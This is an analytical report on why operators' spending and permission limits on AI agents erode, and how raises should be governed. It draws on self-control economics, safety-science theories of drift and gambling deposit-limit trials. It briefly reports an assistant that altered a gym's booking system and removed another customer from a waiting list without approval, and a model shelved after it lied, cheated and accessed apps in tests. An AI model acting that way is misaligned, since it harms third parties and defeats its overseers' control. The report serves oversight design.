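# Why limits on AI agents erode and how raising them should be governed

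## What limits on AI agents are and how they erode

An AI agent is a language-model system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as running code or paying for services. The model itself only produces text, so when it is given a task and proposes an action, ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result. The model then proposes another action, and this loop continues until the model reports that the task is finished or something stops it. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the notes to an academic survey of 30 agent products at the end of 2025, describes agents as systems that work with little human oversight, break high-level goals into subgoals, act on the world through tools, and handle vague instructions and new tasks.

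The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and sets its limits. It may be a student with a coding assistant on a laptop or an insurer with hundreds of agents reading claims. Operators rarely build the model themselves. The AI Agent Index found that most agents are built on a model from one of a few companies, with further layers of software on top, and no single party in that chain bears clear responsibility. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-security agency, people set the goals, constraints and permissions, and the agent acts on them over time. The operator no longer chooses the agent's individual steps once it is running, so the limits are much of what the operator still controls.

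### Why operators set limits

The plainest reason to limit an agent is money. An agent that meets an error often tries again, and even cheap attempts add up. If each attempt costs 5 cents and the agent makes one every two seconds, it spends $90 an hour. A loop that starts on Friday evening will have cost more than $2,000 by Saturday evening.

Losses of about that size do occur. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of overspending from the public issue trackers of 21 agent software projects. The worst cost one user about $2,150. The paper also gathered 47 related entries, mostly requests for spending controls and admissions by maintainers that a control was missing or broken. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries, and in 12 entries the software had no spending cap, though two raters agreed only moderately on how to group the entries. Khan chose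 the projects partly because their users had complained of overspending, so the catalogue shows that the problem recurs in independently built software but does not show how common it is.

Mistakes are another reason to limit agents, and a spending cap does little against many of them. In August 2026, an AI assistant in Australia that had been asked to book gym classes changed the gym's booking system so that it could reserve them outside the permitted period. It also took another customer off a waiting list. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. The agent had done what the user asked for. No plausible spending cap would have prevented the removal, but a rule requiring the agent to ask before changing anyone else's booking might have. Speed makes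 such errors worse, and Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays the report's warning that agents' greater autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm.

Some models also act beyond their assigned tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model before release, after the model had tried to do this in internal tests, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal story.

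Governments now routinely recommend limits on AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote with American and other partners, advises organisations to introduce agents incrementally, keep them to low-risk tasks and strictly control their privileges. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a notice from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), describes a framework in which organisations restrict an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data at the outset, and define checkpoints that require human approval.

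### Kinds of limit

A resource limit caps the money, computing time, number of steps, or tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill for language model use) that an agent may use. For example, a developer might allow a coding agent to spend $20 on a task. A permission limit restricts which actions an agent may take without asking a person. For example, an email assistant might be allowed to draft replies but have to ask before sending them.

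A spending ceiling interrupts people only when the money runs out, and then it stops everything. A permission limit can interrupt them dozens of times a day, each time over something small. This difference matters because people tend to get rid of one large obstacle in a different way than they get rid of fifty small ones.

Limits also differ in how firmly they hold. A hard limit stops activity until its period ends or a separate process changes it. A prepaid travel card works like this: when the balance is gone the shop's terminal declines the card, and the traveller has to go and load more money. A soft limit warns or pauses, but the person who meets it can pass it at once, like a phone's screen-time reminder with a button for fifteen more minutes. One and the same setting can be either. GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* describes a spending cap for a coding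 agent that ends an unattended run outright but, when a person is at the keyboard, prompts for a higher number and carries on from where it stopped. (GitHub calls the cap "soft" for an unrelated reason: a response already under way is allowed to finish, so spending can slightly overshoot.)

Many arrangements fall in between. An operator can add friction, which is any extra effort required to raise a limit, such as more steps, a written reason or a second approver. Or the operator can impose a cooling-off delay, a fixed wait between asking for a raise and the raise taking effect. Raising a limit here means loosening it in any way, whether by increasing a number, widening a permission or removing the limit.

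### Who sets, who asks, who grants

Every limit involves four roles: someone sets it, someone works under it, someone asks to raise it and someone approves the increase. On organisation charts, different people tend to hold these roles, but in practice one person often holds several at once.

| Role | Developer working alone | Team in a large company | Gambling customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the limit | The developer | Finance or security department | The customer |
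| Works under it | The agent, and the developer waiting for its output | The agent, and the team waiting for its output | The customer |
| Asks for a raise | The developer, often at the software's prompt | The team | The customer |
| Grants it | The developer | A manager or the department | In effect the customer; the gambling company applies the change |

A developer working alone decides whether to raise the limit when the task has stalled and they most want to see it finished. They set the limit earlier, probably in a calmer frame of mind and with no half-finished job in front of them, and nobody else is there to remember why it was $20.

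Having one person ask to lift a limit and another approve the request solves that problem only if the approver knows or checks something the requester does not. Suppose a security department has barred agents from the live customer database after one of them deleted records. A manager who lifts the bar at ten at night for an urgent repair may never have heard of the deletion. If so, two people took part in the decision, but neither considered why the limit existed.

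### The forms of erosion

A limit on an AI agent erodes when it protects less because people raise it, grant exceptions or approve requests routinely, without new evidence about risk to justify doing so. Some forms of erosion leave the written limit unchanged.

A limit can erode through repeated raises. If an operator raises a $20 limit by half three times, it goes to $30, then $45, then $67.50, more than three times the original. Each raise sounds modest, but the operator might well have wanted an explanation if asked for $67.50 on the first day. An operator can also remove a limit in one step, by deleting it or by switching a permission from "ask me" to "always allow".

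Temporary exceptions that become permanent are harder to notice, because there was a good reason for them at the start. An agent gets access to a folder for an afternoon's work and still has it months later. Sometimes the operator forgets to revoke the access, and sometimes the software makes that difficult. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that users of one desktop agent could not withdraw file access within a session once they had granted it, and that reopened sessions kept the access. Security specialists call this gradual build-up of access "privilege creep", and HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI* lists it among the risks of agents.

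Under routine approval, the limit stays in force and the agent asks every time, but the person always says yes and at some point stops reading the requests. The cause is usually called approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many approval requests. It often ends in auto-approval, a setting that lets the agent act without asking each time. Until auto-approval is turned on, an inspector who looked only at the settings would find nothing wrong. The evidence of erosion is in the record of decisions, including how many requests the agent made, how many the person refused, and how long each answer took.

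Finally, a limit may be so high that it never binds. Operators sometimes get there through one large raise meant to be the last ("make it $5,000 so it stops bothering us"). Sometimes they set the limit that high from the start, so there was no protection to erode. A high limit can still be useful if it would stop the agent before it does the harm the operator had in mind when setting it. A ceiling of $500 on tasks that usually cost $15 will almost never come into play, but it would have cut the worst loss in Khan's catalogue by about three quarters. A ceiling of $5,000 would have let the whole loss through.

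### Telling erosion from adjustment

Raising a limit is often sensible. Operators usually set the first limit by guesswork, before they know how much a task requires, and a limit that is too strict wastes work and tempts people to remove it. Government advisers also expect limits to loosen over time. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports the recommendation that autonomy should increase "only as confidence and assurance measures mature". The number of times a limit has been raised therefore cannot show by itself that the limit is eroding.

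A raise to an agent's limit should be judged by whether it follows new evidence about need and risk, or only the fact that the agent hit the limit. Evidence about need includes how much of the task remains and what finishing it will cost. Evidence about risk includes the agent's conduct so far and the damage it could do with a higher limit. The operator learns a little from the agent hitting the limit, namely that it has used more than planned. But a working agent on a larger job than expected and a broken agent in a retry loop can both hit the limit, and the operator can't tell which has happened from the message "limit reached".

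Some raises are adjustments. For example, suppose an operator gives an agent $50 to convert 400 old files to a new format, and the agent runs out of money. The operator opens the log and sees that the agent has converted 210 files at about 24 cents each, the automatic checks pass, and the agent has touched nothing outside its folder. The remaining 190 files should cost around $45, so the operator raises the limit to $100 for this job only.

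In another case, the same agent, with the same job and $50 limit, reaches that limit at the end of a long day. When a dialog box offers to continue with a higher limit, the operator enters $100 without opening the log. The log shows that the agent converted 60 files for about $15, then spent $35 trying to convert one damaged file. The new limit allows another $50 of attempts. Even if the log had shown no problems, the operator would have raised the limit only because the agent had stopped, and an operator who does that will also raise it for a broken agent.

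The same distinction between adjustment and erosion applies to permission limits. A person who checks 200 of an email assistant's drafts, corrects none of them, and then lets it send routine replies without asking is adjusting the limit. The limit erodes if the person grants that permission because the eleventh request of the morning was annoying.

Applying the test to a $5 raise doesn't require auditing a log. A glance at whether the agent's last ten steps differ from one another would expose most loops, and the effort can grow with the stakes. A more serious objection is that people can always find a reason for a raise. "The task is important" was true before the agent started and will still be true after the next raise, so it supports any number of raises equally. A useful check is whether the evidence could have come out differently and led to a refusal, which is true of the cost per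 file but not of the task's importance.

### Why gambling records are relevant

No published study appears to have followed operators of AI agents for long enough to sort their limit increases by this test. Online gambling companies, however, have years of timestamped records of customers' deposits, the limits they set for themselves and their later changes to those limits, so researchers can study what customers did rather than what they remember doing. These customers practise precommitment, which means restricting one's own later choices, and they hold all four roles at once, much like the developer working alone.

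A deposit limit caps how much money a customer can pay into a gambling account in a day, week or month. Once the customer reaches it, the company refuses further deposits until the period ends. Customers can usually lower the limit at once, but in many countries an increase takes effect only after a cooling-off delay.

A gambler's deposit limit guards mainly against the gambler's own later wishes, whereas an agent's limit guards against faults in the agent as well. Raising an agent's limit may also allow work that somebody needs, while a gambler is rarely better off with more money in the account. Gambling records can therefore show how people treat a limit when they reach it, but they are much weaker evidence of how often raising it is the right decision.

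## Theories of why people and organisations undo their own limits

Economists usually say that a person who sets a limit and later lifts it does so because what they want has changed. Researchers who study accidents in organisations point to slow changes in what people regard as normal, which can happen without anybody feeling tempted. Both explanations can be true of the same office, but they lead to different predictions about when limits will be raised and which safeguards would prevent the bad increases.

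### Planning calmly and choosing under temptation

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) sets out a simple version of the economic account to study smartphone use. Let x be the amount of something tempting that a person consumes, such as hours of social media or money staked on bets. When planning ahead, the person values x by a utility function u(x), the enjoyment minus the drawbacks. When the moment comes, they choose as if the value were u(x) + γx. Here γ (gamma) measures temptation, the extra pull of each unit at the moment of choice, which the person ignores when planning. If γ is zero, they carry out the plan, and if it is above zero, they consume more than they would have chosen in advance.

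People can also misjudge their own temptation. Allcott and colleagues write γ for the temptation a person feels and γ̃ for the temptation they expect to feel. A fully sophisticated person predicts it correctly (γ̃ = γ), a fully naive person expects none (γ̃ = 0), and someone in between expects temptation but underestimates it.

In an invented example, u(x) = 10x − x²/2, where x is spending in tens of dollars. The planner's best choice is x = 10, or $100. With γ = 4, the best choice in the moment is x = 14, or $140. A person who expects γ̃ = 1 predicts spending $110, so they take only a small precaution.

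Attaching a cost to passing a limit can fail when the planner underestimates temptation. In *Futile Attempts at Self-Control*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2009) studied people who can impose a cost k on their own later consumption, which is one way to represent friction. Suppose our planner sets a limit of $100 and attaches a cost k to any raise. The gain a tempted person sees in passing the limit is γ²/2, where γ is the strength of temptation. The planner expects γ̃ = 1, calculates a gain of 0.5, and sets k = 1 to be safe. But γ is actually 4 and the gain is 8, so the person pays the cost and raises the limit. Because the gain grows with the square of temptation, somebody who underestimates their temptation by half will calculate only a quarter of the friction they need.

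A person whose limit is too weak to hold ends up worse off than with no limit, because they put up with the friction and overspend anyway. In a model of time-inconsistent preferences, Heidhues and Kőszegi found that better self-knowledge can make people worse off. A fully naive person doesn't bother with a limit, so they waste nothing on one. The person who does worst is one who understands themselves almost perfectly but rules out that their temptation is as strong as it really is, because they may take on a commitment that is slightly too weak.

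Something like this may have happened to the savers in *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018). John offered low-income people an account in which they chose their own instalment plan and the penalty for breaking it. Average savings at the bank rose substantially, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money. John suggests that the penalties may have been too low to overcome the clients' self-control problems. The default rate alone can't establish this, because people also miss payments when their income falls.

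There is some evidence that naivety is usually mild. In the screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people in the control group underestimated their future use by about 4%. But temptation accounts for only part of a person's use, so people may underestimate its effect by a larger percentage.

The full model also includes habit. Today's consumption adds to a stock of habit that increases tomorrow's demand and fades at an estimated rate. Raising a limit once can therefore make another raise more likely, even if temptation stays the same. The closest parallel for an operator is probably a workflow that has come to depend on a more expensive agent.

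### Why a delay might help

Laibson's older model, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, attributes the conflict to how people weigh time. A person gives the present a weight of 1 and later periods weights of βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The factor δ represents ordinary patience and is close to 1. The factor β, which is below 1, reduces the weight of every later period relative to the present.

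Suppose a raise brings a benefit of 10 on the day and a harm of 13 the day after, with β = 0.6 and δ close enough to 1 to ignore. A week ahead, both are in the future, so the person discounts both by β, compares 6 with 7.8, and decides against the raise. On the day, only the harm is discounted, so the person compares 10 with 7.8 and wants the raise, although they have learned nothing new.

Allcott and colleagues note that their model makes similar predictions. Laibson's model also helps explain why delays work. In it, a consumer can put money into an asset that they must start selling one period before the cash arrives. A cooling-off delay works in much the same way. A decision made today can change only tomorrow's spending, and today's impatience gives the person no special reason to want to overspend tomorrow. But the delay has to be long enough that the reward is no longer immediate, and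 a five-minute wait during an evening's gambling is probably too short.

Neither model requires a craving in the medical sense. For an operator, γ could represent the pull of a nearly finished job, provided that the operator would have refused to give that pull any weight when planning. This condition is hard to check, because an operator who adds $40 at ten at night may be impatient or may have just learned that a client needs the files by morning.

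### Commitment against flexibility

If temptation were the only problem, the best limit would be one that nobody could raise. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models what happens when people also learn something after setting the limit. A person divides money between now and later. Before spending, they learn how much they need money now, which nobody else can observe. However large or small that need is, they are also tempted to spend too much now.

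It is best to leave every choice open when there is no temptation. Temptation is a reason to restrict choices, and if no new information will arrive, it is best to allow only one. If new information may arrive, a limit strict enough to block increases driven by temptation will also block some that the information justifies.

In another invented example, a job can merit any amount of spending from $0 to $200, all equally likely, and an operator in the moment spends 25% more than the job merits. Under a simple version of the model, the best fixed cap is about $167. The operator would reach that cap on any job that merits $133 or more, and the cap equals the average amount those jobs merit. The cap still does harm, because one job in six merits more than it allows. If temptation led the operator to spend double what each job merits, the best cap would fall to about $133 and would cut short a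 third of all jobs. Amador and colleagues prove the general result that stronger temptation calls for a stricter limit.

A cap is justified because the highest requests carry little information about need. A moderate request could come from a tempted person or from an honest person with a greater need, so there is a case for allowing it. Above some amount, no possible need would justify the request. In the example, no job merits more than $200, so an operator who wants $230 must be overspending.

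The best arrangement may also include friction. Economists call a burden that benefits nobody, such as a pointless form, "money burning". Amador and colleagues found conditions under which a plain cap works best without it. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, corrected two of their results and showed that money burning can be part of the best contract, even for the people with the most urgent need. So theory does not rule out requiring effort or waiting time for a raise that is then granted.

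The most useful part of the model for governing raises is probably its assumption that only the person concerned can observe the need, which is why the trade-off exists. Amador and colleagues point out that if an outsider could verify the need, a contract could make spending depend on it directly and avoid the temptation altogether. Much of what justifies raising an agent's limit is in its log, where others can check it, whereas a gambler who wants to deposit more has little to show anyone. Some of the need still stays private, such as how much a team would lose by finishing on Tuesday instead of Monday.

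The model also extends to limits that one party imposes on another. Amador and colleagues apply it to citizens who restrain a government that likes spending more than they do, and to parents and children. The parties must disagree, but the source of their disagreement does not matter, so the model would also fit a security department that sets limits for a project team. Halac and Yared, who also study governments biased towards present spending, observe that a fiscal constitution cannot prescribe a policy for every contingency, so some discretion may be worth allowing despite its drawbacks. A company's rules for its agents cannot cover every contingency either.

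### Drift under cost and workload pressure

In all these models, someone chooses to raise a limit and can, in principle, regret it. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety scientist, described how protection can disappear without any such choice. His *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) presents work as movement within a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work.

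Inside the space, people have many ways to do their jobs and keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Management pushes for lower costs and workers look for less effort, so the variations tend to move away from the economic and workload boundaries and towards the boundary of safe work. No comparable pressure pushes back day by day, so the work drifts until somebody crosses the safety boundary, perhaps through an ordinary variation.

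Layers of protection can hide this movement, because when several safeguards cover the same hazard, breaching one has no visible effect. Whether one person's shortcut is safe then depends on the shortcuts other people have taken. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for harbour design, cargo, passenger numbers, scheduling and the running of the ship had each made decisions that suited their own work, and none of them could see the combined effect.

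The same could happen with an agent that has a spending cap and needs approval before it changes live data. The finance team raises the cap, reasoning that a person approves the risky actions anyway. The engineers turn on auto-approval, reasoning that the cap will contain any damage. Each decision would be defensible if the other safeguard were still intact.

Rasmussen was sceptical of two common remedies. He argued that wider margins often fail because people adapt to them and use them up, and that safety campaigns counter cost pressure only while they continue. He preferred to make the boundary visible and give people practice in working near it. For an agent's limit, this would mean telling whoever approves an increase what harm the limit is meant to prevent and how close the new limit comes to allowing it.

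A weakness of Rasmussen's evidence is that it comes largely from accident inquiries, which start from organisations that had accidents and so provide little information about those that drifted and recovered, or never drifted. The simulation study *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift by putting the safety system under pressure to improve performance. This result supports the logic of the theory but doesn't show how often real organisations behave this way.

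### How exceptions become normal

Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, studied how people inside an organisation come to accept a danger they have already noticed. Her main case is the loss of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*. *Challenger* broke up in 1986 after hot gas escaped past the O-rings, rubber seals in its booster rockets. *Columbia* was lost in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing. In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes how NASA's engineers had seen such damage for years before each accident, analysed it and judged the shuttles safe to fly. She calls this the normalisation of deviance.

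The process starts with a decision that seems reasonable. If nothing goes wrong, it becomes a precedent, and newcomers learn it as normal practice. The warnings at NASA were also hard to read. After a flight with damage, the next often had less or none, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Some incidents were so unusual that people did not expect them to recur, and others were so frequent that they came to look normal. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes one of the apparent fixes, a heat-resistant putty added as a further seal. The shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to regard the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk.

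According to Vaughan, NASA always stopped flights to repair faults that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct. But it lacked the time and money to thoroughly study ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. An organisation could likewise shut down an agent at once after a dramatic failure and still let the agent's everyday limits erode.

Formal review did not stop the slide either. NASA had a four-tier review before each launch, open to everyone and adversarial by design. But the senior reviewers relied on the project groups for their information and analysis, so at each review they confirmed the judgement they were meant to test. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the organisation's structure kept the people responsible for oversight from seeing how serious the problem was, even though nobody was hiding anything. A second approver who sees only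 the requester's summary is in the same position.

The reforms after *Challenger* weakened over time too. NASA created a new safety office, but safety staff at its centres still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. Later budget cuts reduced their numbers, while each safe return strengthened the belief that the shuttle was a proven vehicle. A procedure for raising limits can presumably weaken in the same way as the limits it protects.

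Past success is some evidence of safety, but it is a mistake to give it too much weight. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before *Challenger*. A vehicle with a 12% chance of disaster on every flight would still get through 24 flights about one time in twenty. An operator raising limits can be misled more easily, because even if one raise in twenty leads to a serious loss, the chance of granting twenty in a row without such a loss is better than one in three.

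The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied Vaughan's idea to AI. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quoted by Willison (2025), he argues that companies let unreliable model outputs trigger consequential actions, that this usually goes well, and that over time they relax or skip human oversight because "it worked last time". He offers this as an observation about the industry and does not measure how often it happens.

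### What the theories predict about raises

If temptation drives raises, requests should cluster when people hit the limit, and many requesters should change their minds soon afterwards. If drift and precedent drive them, requests should accumulate during long runs of success, and hardly anyone would withdraw one the next day, because the raise would still seem normal. An organisation could test which explanation fits its own requests by holding a sample of them for a day, then asking whether the requesters still want the raise.

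Precedent matters most when each raise starts from the last one. Suppose a team gives an agent a daily limit of $100, raises it by half every time the agent hits it, and never lowers it. After six raises, the limit is about $1,139, and a faulty agent can spend more than eleven times as much in a day as the team first thought tolerable.

The result depends on each raise being permanent and proportional to the current limit. If the limit went back to $100 every morning and the team allowed one raise a day, it would never exceed $150. If the raises were permanent but always $50, six raises would bring the limit to $400. Even $1,139 could be a sensible limit for a team whose workload had grown elevenfold.

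A delay has a cost as well as a benefit. For a second illustration, suppose that an operator imposes a four-hour delay on every request for a raise, and that waiting costs $50 an hour in idle work. Each request then costs $200. If 5% of requests would lead to a loss of $20,000, the average request carries an expected loss of $1,000. A delay that stops 40% of the harmful raises saves $400 of this, for a net gain of $200 per request. Changing any one of the assumptions can reverse the result:

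| Change to the example | Average saving per request | Cost of the delay | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $400 | $200 | Gain of $200 |
| 1% of requests are harmful, not 5% | $80 | $200 | Loss of $120 |
| The delay stops 10% of harmful raises, not 40% | $100 | $200 | Loss of $100 |
| A harmful raise costs $5,000, not $20,000 | $100 | $200 | Loss of $100 |
| Waiting costs $150 an hour, not $50 | $400 | $600 | Loss of $200 |

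With the other numbers unchanged, the delay breaks even if it stops 20% of harmful raises. The theories differ most on what share it would stop. A delay can stop a tempted person by lasting until the temptation fades. If the cause is drift, a four-hour delay changes nothing unless somebody uses the time to read the log or consult a person who remembers why the limit exists.

An operator can also increase the net gain by delaying fewer requests. Suppose a quick check picks out 20 of every 100 requests, including four of the five harmful ones. Delaying only those 20 lets one harmful request through without a wait, but it costs $4,000 and saves $32,000, a net gain of $28,000. Delaying all 100 costs $20,000 and saves $40,000, a net gain of $20,000. Under either rule, people who expect to wait may ask for a much higher limit the first time, an effect these figures don't include.

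### Gamblers and operators compared

These theories also suggest that evidence about gamblers should apply less well to companies that run agents than to developers who run them alone, because the processes Rasmussen and Vaughan describe play a larger role in companies.

The difference matters most for delays, because a craving may well fade overnight, but a deadline gets closer. If a delay works on gamblers mainly by letting an urge pass, the same delay could be less effective for an operator and more disruptive.

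| | Gambler with a deposit limit | Operator of an AI agent | Consequence for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose limit it is | Usually self-imposed | Self-imposed by a lone developer; often delegated to another department in a company | Gambling evidence fits the lone developer best |
| What creates the pressure to raise it | Craving, or the wish to win back losses | Deadlines, stalled work, irritation at interruptions | Waiting may weaken a craving but add to the pressure of a deadline |
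| What the extra money buys | More gambling, which on average loses money | Useful work, or more of the same error | Wrongly refusing a raise costs an operator more |
| Whether anyone can check the reason | Seldom, since the reason is usually a wish | Often, from logs, costs and remaining work | An operator can make raises depend on evidence |
| Who decides | One person | One person, or several who each see part of the picture | Gambling records say little about drift between departments or about second approval |

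## Randomised trials of gambling deposit limits

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance and treat each group differently. Because people don't choose their group, a later difference between large groups is probably due to the treatment. Researchers have run several such trials with real gamblers to test ways of getting them to set a deposit limit or to choose a lower one. None varied how long customers had to wait to raise their limit, so none can show what a cooling-off delay achieves. But some recorded how many customers later loosened their limits, and under what rules.

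### Asking new customers to set a limit

In 2016, Paf, a publicly governed online gambling company in Finland's Åland Islands, began randomly varying whether and when it invited new customers to set a deposit limit. In *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) followed 4,328 of these customers for 90 days. All of them gambled mainly on online slot machines. One group saw an invitation to set a weekly limit while registering, another just before making a first deposit, and a third just afterwards. The control group saw no invitation but could find the same tool in a menu. Customers could decline to set a limit or choose any amount.

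| When Paf asked | Customers | Set a limit | Of those, reached it at least once | Of those, raised or removed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (control group) | 1,065 | 6.5% | 74% | 40.6% |
| At registration | 1,098 | 45.0% | 47% | 31.4% |
| Before the first deposit | 1,110 | 38.8% | 53% | 29.2% |
| After the first deposit | 1,055 | 21.9% | 61% | 39.0% |

Customers set many more limits when invited to, especially when the invitation came early, but the invitation did not reduce losses. Over the 90 days, 79.2% of customers in the control group lost money, compared with between 77.5% and 80.5% in the other groups. Customers who lost money also lost similar amounts with and without an invitation. The same was true of the most active tenth of customers, who had the most to gain from a limit.

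Limits could still reduce losses despite this result. The prompts raised the share of customers with a limit from 6.5% to about 35% on average. If having a limit cut a customer's losses by a fifth, prompting would have reduced average losses by only about 6%. The trial could easily have missed an effect of that size, since its margin of error ran from a reduction of roughly 20% to an increase of roughly 7%. About a quarter of the customers also never gambled with Paf again after their first day, so they had no further losses there for a limit to reduce. Ivanova and colleagues say that they tested the prompt, not the limit, and that testing the limit would require something like assigning people a mandatory limit of a certain size.

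Still, many of these limits were low enough to matter. The median weekly limit was €50 in each of the three groups that saw a prompt, and about half the people in those groups who set a limit reached it at least once.

### Raising a limit despite a seven-day wait

When a customer tried to deposit more than the limit allowed, Paf refused the deposit and displayed a link that read "Click here to change the limit." Reductions took effect at once, while increases and removals took effect after seven days. Even so, 399 of the 1,225 customers who set a limit, about a third, raised or removed it within the 90 days. Only 74 lowered their limit without raising or removing it.

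The trial can't show whether a seven-day wait works, because all four groups had the same wait, including the control group. Without the wait, the share who loosened their limits might have been two-thirds or still a third.

Under the rules, the wait did prevent a customer who reached a weekly limit on Saturday night from depositing more with Paf that week, because any increase would take effect after the week had ended. Monthly limits had less protection, since a customer who reached one on the 10th could have a higher one by the 17th, with almost half the month left. A delay makes a limit a hard limit for the current period only if it lasts at least as long as the rest of that period.

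A third of these customers loosened their limits despite having to wait a week. If temptation in the moment were the main reason for raises, that delay should have removed much of the motive. New customers had little experience to base a limit on, so some of the raises may have corrected a bad guess. Other customers may have expected to still want to deposit more the following week.

Some customers may also have asked for a higher limit on impulse and then forgotten about it. Ivanova and colleagues describe the change as taking effect after seven days and mention no second confirmation. If none was required, customers who changed their minds had to remember to cancel the request. At the British company bet365, customers who want a higher limit must wait 24 hours and then confirm the request, so a forgotten request lapses. Whether customers have to confirm may matter as much as the length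 of the wait, but none of these trials compared the two rules.

Among customers who lost money, those who raised or removed their limits lost roughly two to three and a half times as much as those in the same group who had never set one. In the two groups that saw a prompt before depositing, people who set a limit and kept it lost about 33% and 44% less than those who set none. Neither comparison shows how raising a limit affects a person's losses, because heavy gamblers reach their limits more often and so have more occasions to raise them. Ivanova and colleagues suggest using raises as a warning sign to find customers who may need help, which requires only that raises be correlated with heavy losses.

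### Messages to people who had declined a limit

Since May 2019, Australian betting sites have had to make customers either set a deposit limit or opt out. Heirene and Gainsbury, in *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, tested whether a message could persuade regular bettors who had no limit to set one. Four betting companies sent customers messages by email or inside their accounts, and a control group received nothing. After the researchers excluded ineligible customers, 26,560 remained.

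Within five days of a message, 161 of the 22,743 people contacted had set a limit (0.71%), compared with 3 of the 3,817 in the control group (0.08%). This is about one extra limit for every 160 people contacted. Neither the wording nor the channel made a clear difference. The best predictor of setting a limit was having had one before, and many of the people who responded had previously removed a limit. Reminders can therefore lead a few people to restore limits they had removed.

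Heirene and Gainsbury also compared betting by 153 customers who had set a limit with betting by 153 who had not, over the 90 days before and the 90 days after the limits were set. Those who set limits reduced their average stakes, their losses and their number of bets per betting day by more than the others did. For example, among customers who had lost about $527 in the earlier period, losses fell by about $272 more for those with a limit. The researchers found no clear difference for the heaviest bettors, but the comparison included few heavy bettors without limits.

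This comparison is not randomised, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because customers were randomly assigned to receive a message but chose for themselves whether to set a limit. Someone who had already decided to bet less may well have set a limit for that reason, and would have cut back without it. The researchers picked the 153 comparison customers at random and adjusted for earlier betting, but neither step can show who had already decided to bet less. Some of those who set limits may also have moved their betting to another company, which the data would not show.

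A properly randomised comparison would set the losses of everyone who received a message against the losses of everyone who did not. If each extra limit did save its owner $272, the average saving across everyone contacted would be less than $2, because there was only one extra limit for every 160 people. That is too small to detect when customers' losses over the previous 90 days averaged $1,745, with a standard deviation of about $18,000. Most trials of this kind have the same problem, because people seldom act on the invitations they receive.

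Hing, Browne and colleagues (2022), in *A behavioural trial of voluntary opt-out pre-commitment for online wagering in Australia*, studied the same national scheme without the betting companies' help, to avoid conflicts of interest. Despite the title, they randomised text messages rather than the opt-out rule. Some bettors received messages weekly or fortnightly for four weeks, and the researchers compared survey answers from before and after. The messages had no detectable effect on whether people set a deposit limit or how often they reviewed an existing one.

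Surprisingly, 18.4% of people who had no limits at the start set a deposit limit during the four weeks, whether or not they received messages. Hing and colleagues suspect that the opening survey prompted them by making them think about their betting. This is plausible, but everybody took the survey, so the trial could not test it. The volunteers may also have been thinking about limits already.

In one of the surveys, 50.7% of people with a deposit limit said they had increased it in the past year. In the other, 35.8% said they had done so in the past four weeks. If a different 35.8% raised their limits every four weeks, everyone would have done so within three months, so either the two samples differ a lot or the same people keep raising their limits. Both samples deliberately included many people with gambling problems, and the answers relied on memory, so neither figure applies to bettors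 in general.

Many of the limits were also too high to have much effect. In the two surveys, 37.3% and 53.6% of people with a limit had set it to at least double their usual deposit, and 6.9% and 14.2% had set it to at least ten times their usual deposit. Yet over 93% of people with limits called them helpful. Staff might likewise call their AI agents' spending caps useful even if the caps never blocked any spending.

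### Changing the screen where people choose a limit

bet365's standard screen offered customers a menu of possible limits that went up to £100,000. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies psychology to public policy, suspected that the large figures acted as anchors, meaning numbers that pull people's choices towards them even when they are irrelevant. In a trial published in January 2021, it invited 45,000 existing customers without a limit to set one. Some saw the usual menu, some saw a menu that stopped at £250, and others saw an empty box in which to type an amount. All of them could set a limit as high as £100,000.

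Only 1,731 people set a limit, but the screen clearly affected the amounts they chose. The shorter menu reduced limits by an estimated 45% and the empty box by an estimated 46%. The team converted daily, weekly and monthly limits into daily equivalents and used a method that kept a few very large limits from dominating the result.

Lower limits did not clearly lead to lower deposits. Among people who set a limit, the team estimated that deposits over the next 30 days were 4.4% lower with the shorter menu and 18% lower with the empty box, but either difference could be due to chance. The team calculated that it would need about 9,750 people with limits to detect an 18% reduction, over five times as many as it had. The new limits may also have been too high to affect deposits. Among people who used the empty box, the median limit still allowed about £210 over 30 days, while the median customer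 in the whole trial deposited £100.

By day 30, some of these limits had already gone:

| Screen | Median limit, per day | Share who had removed the limit by day 30 | Average increase among those who kept one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu up to £100,000 | £14.30 | 15% | £11 |
| Menu up to £250 | £8.30 | 15.9% | £68 |
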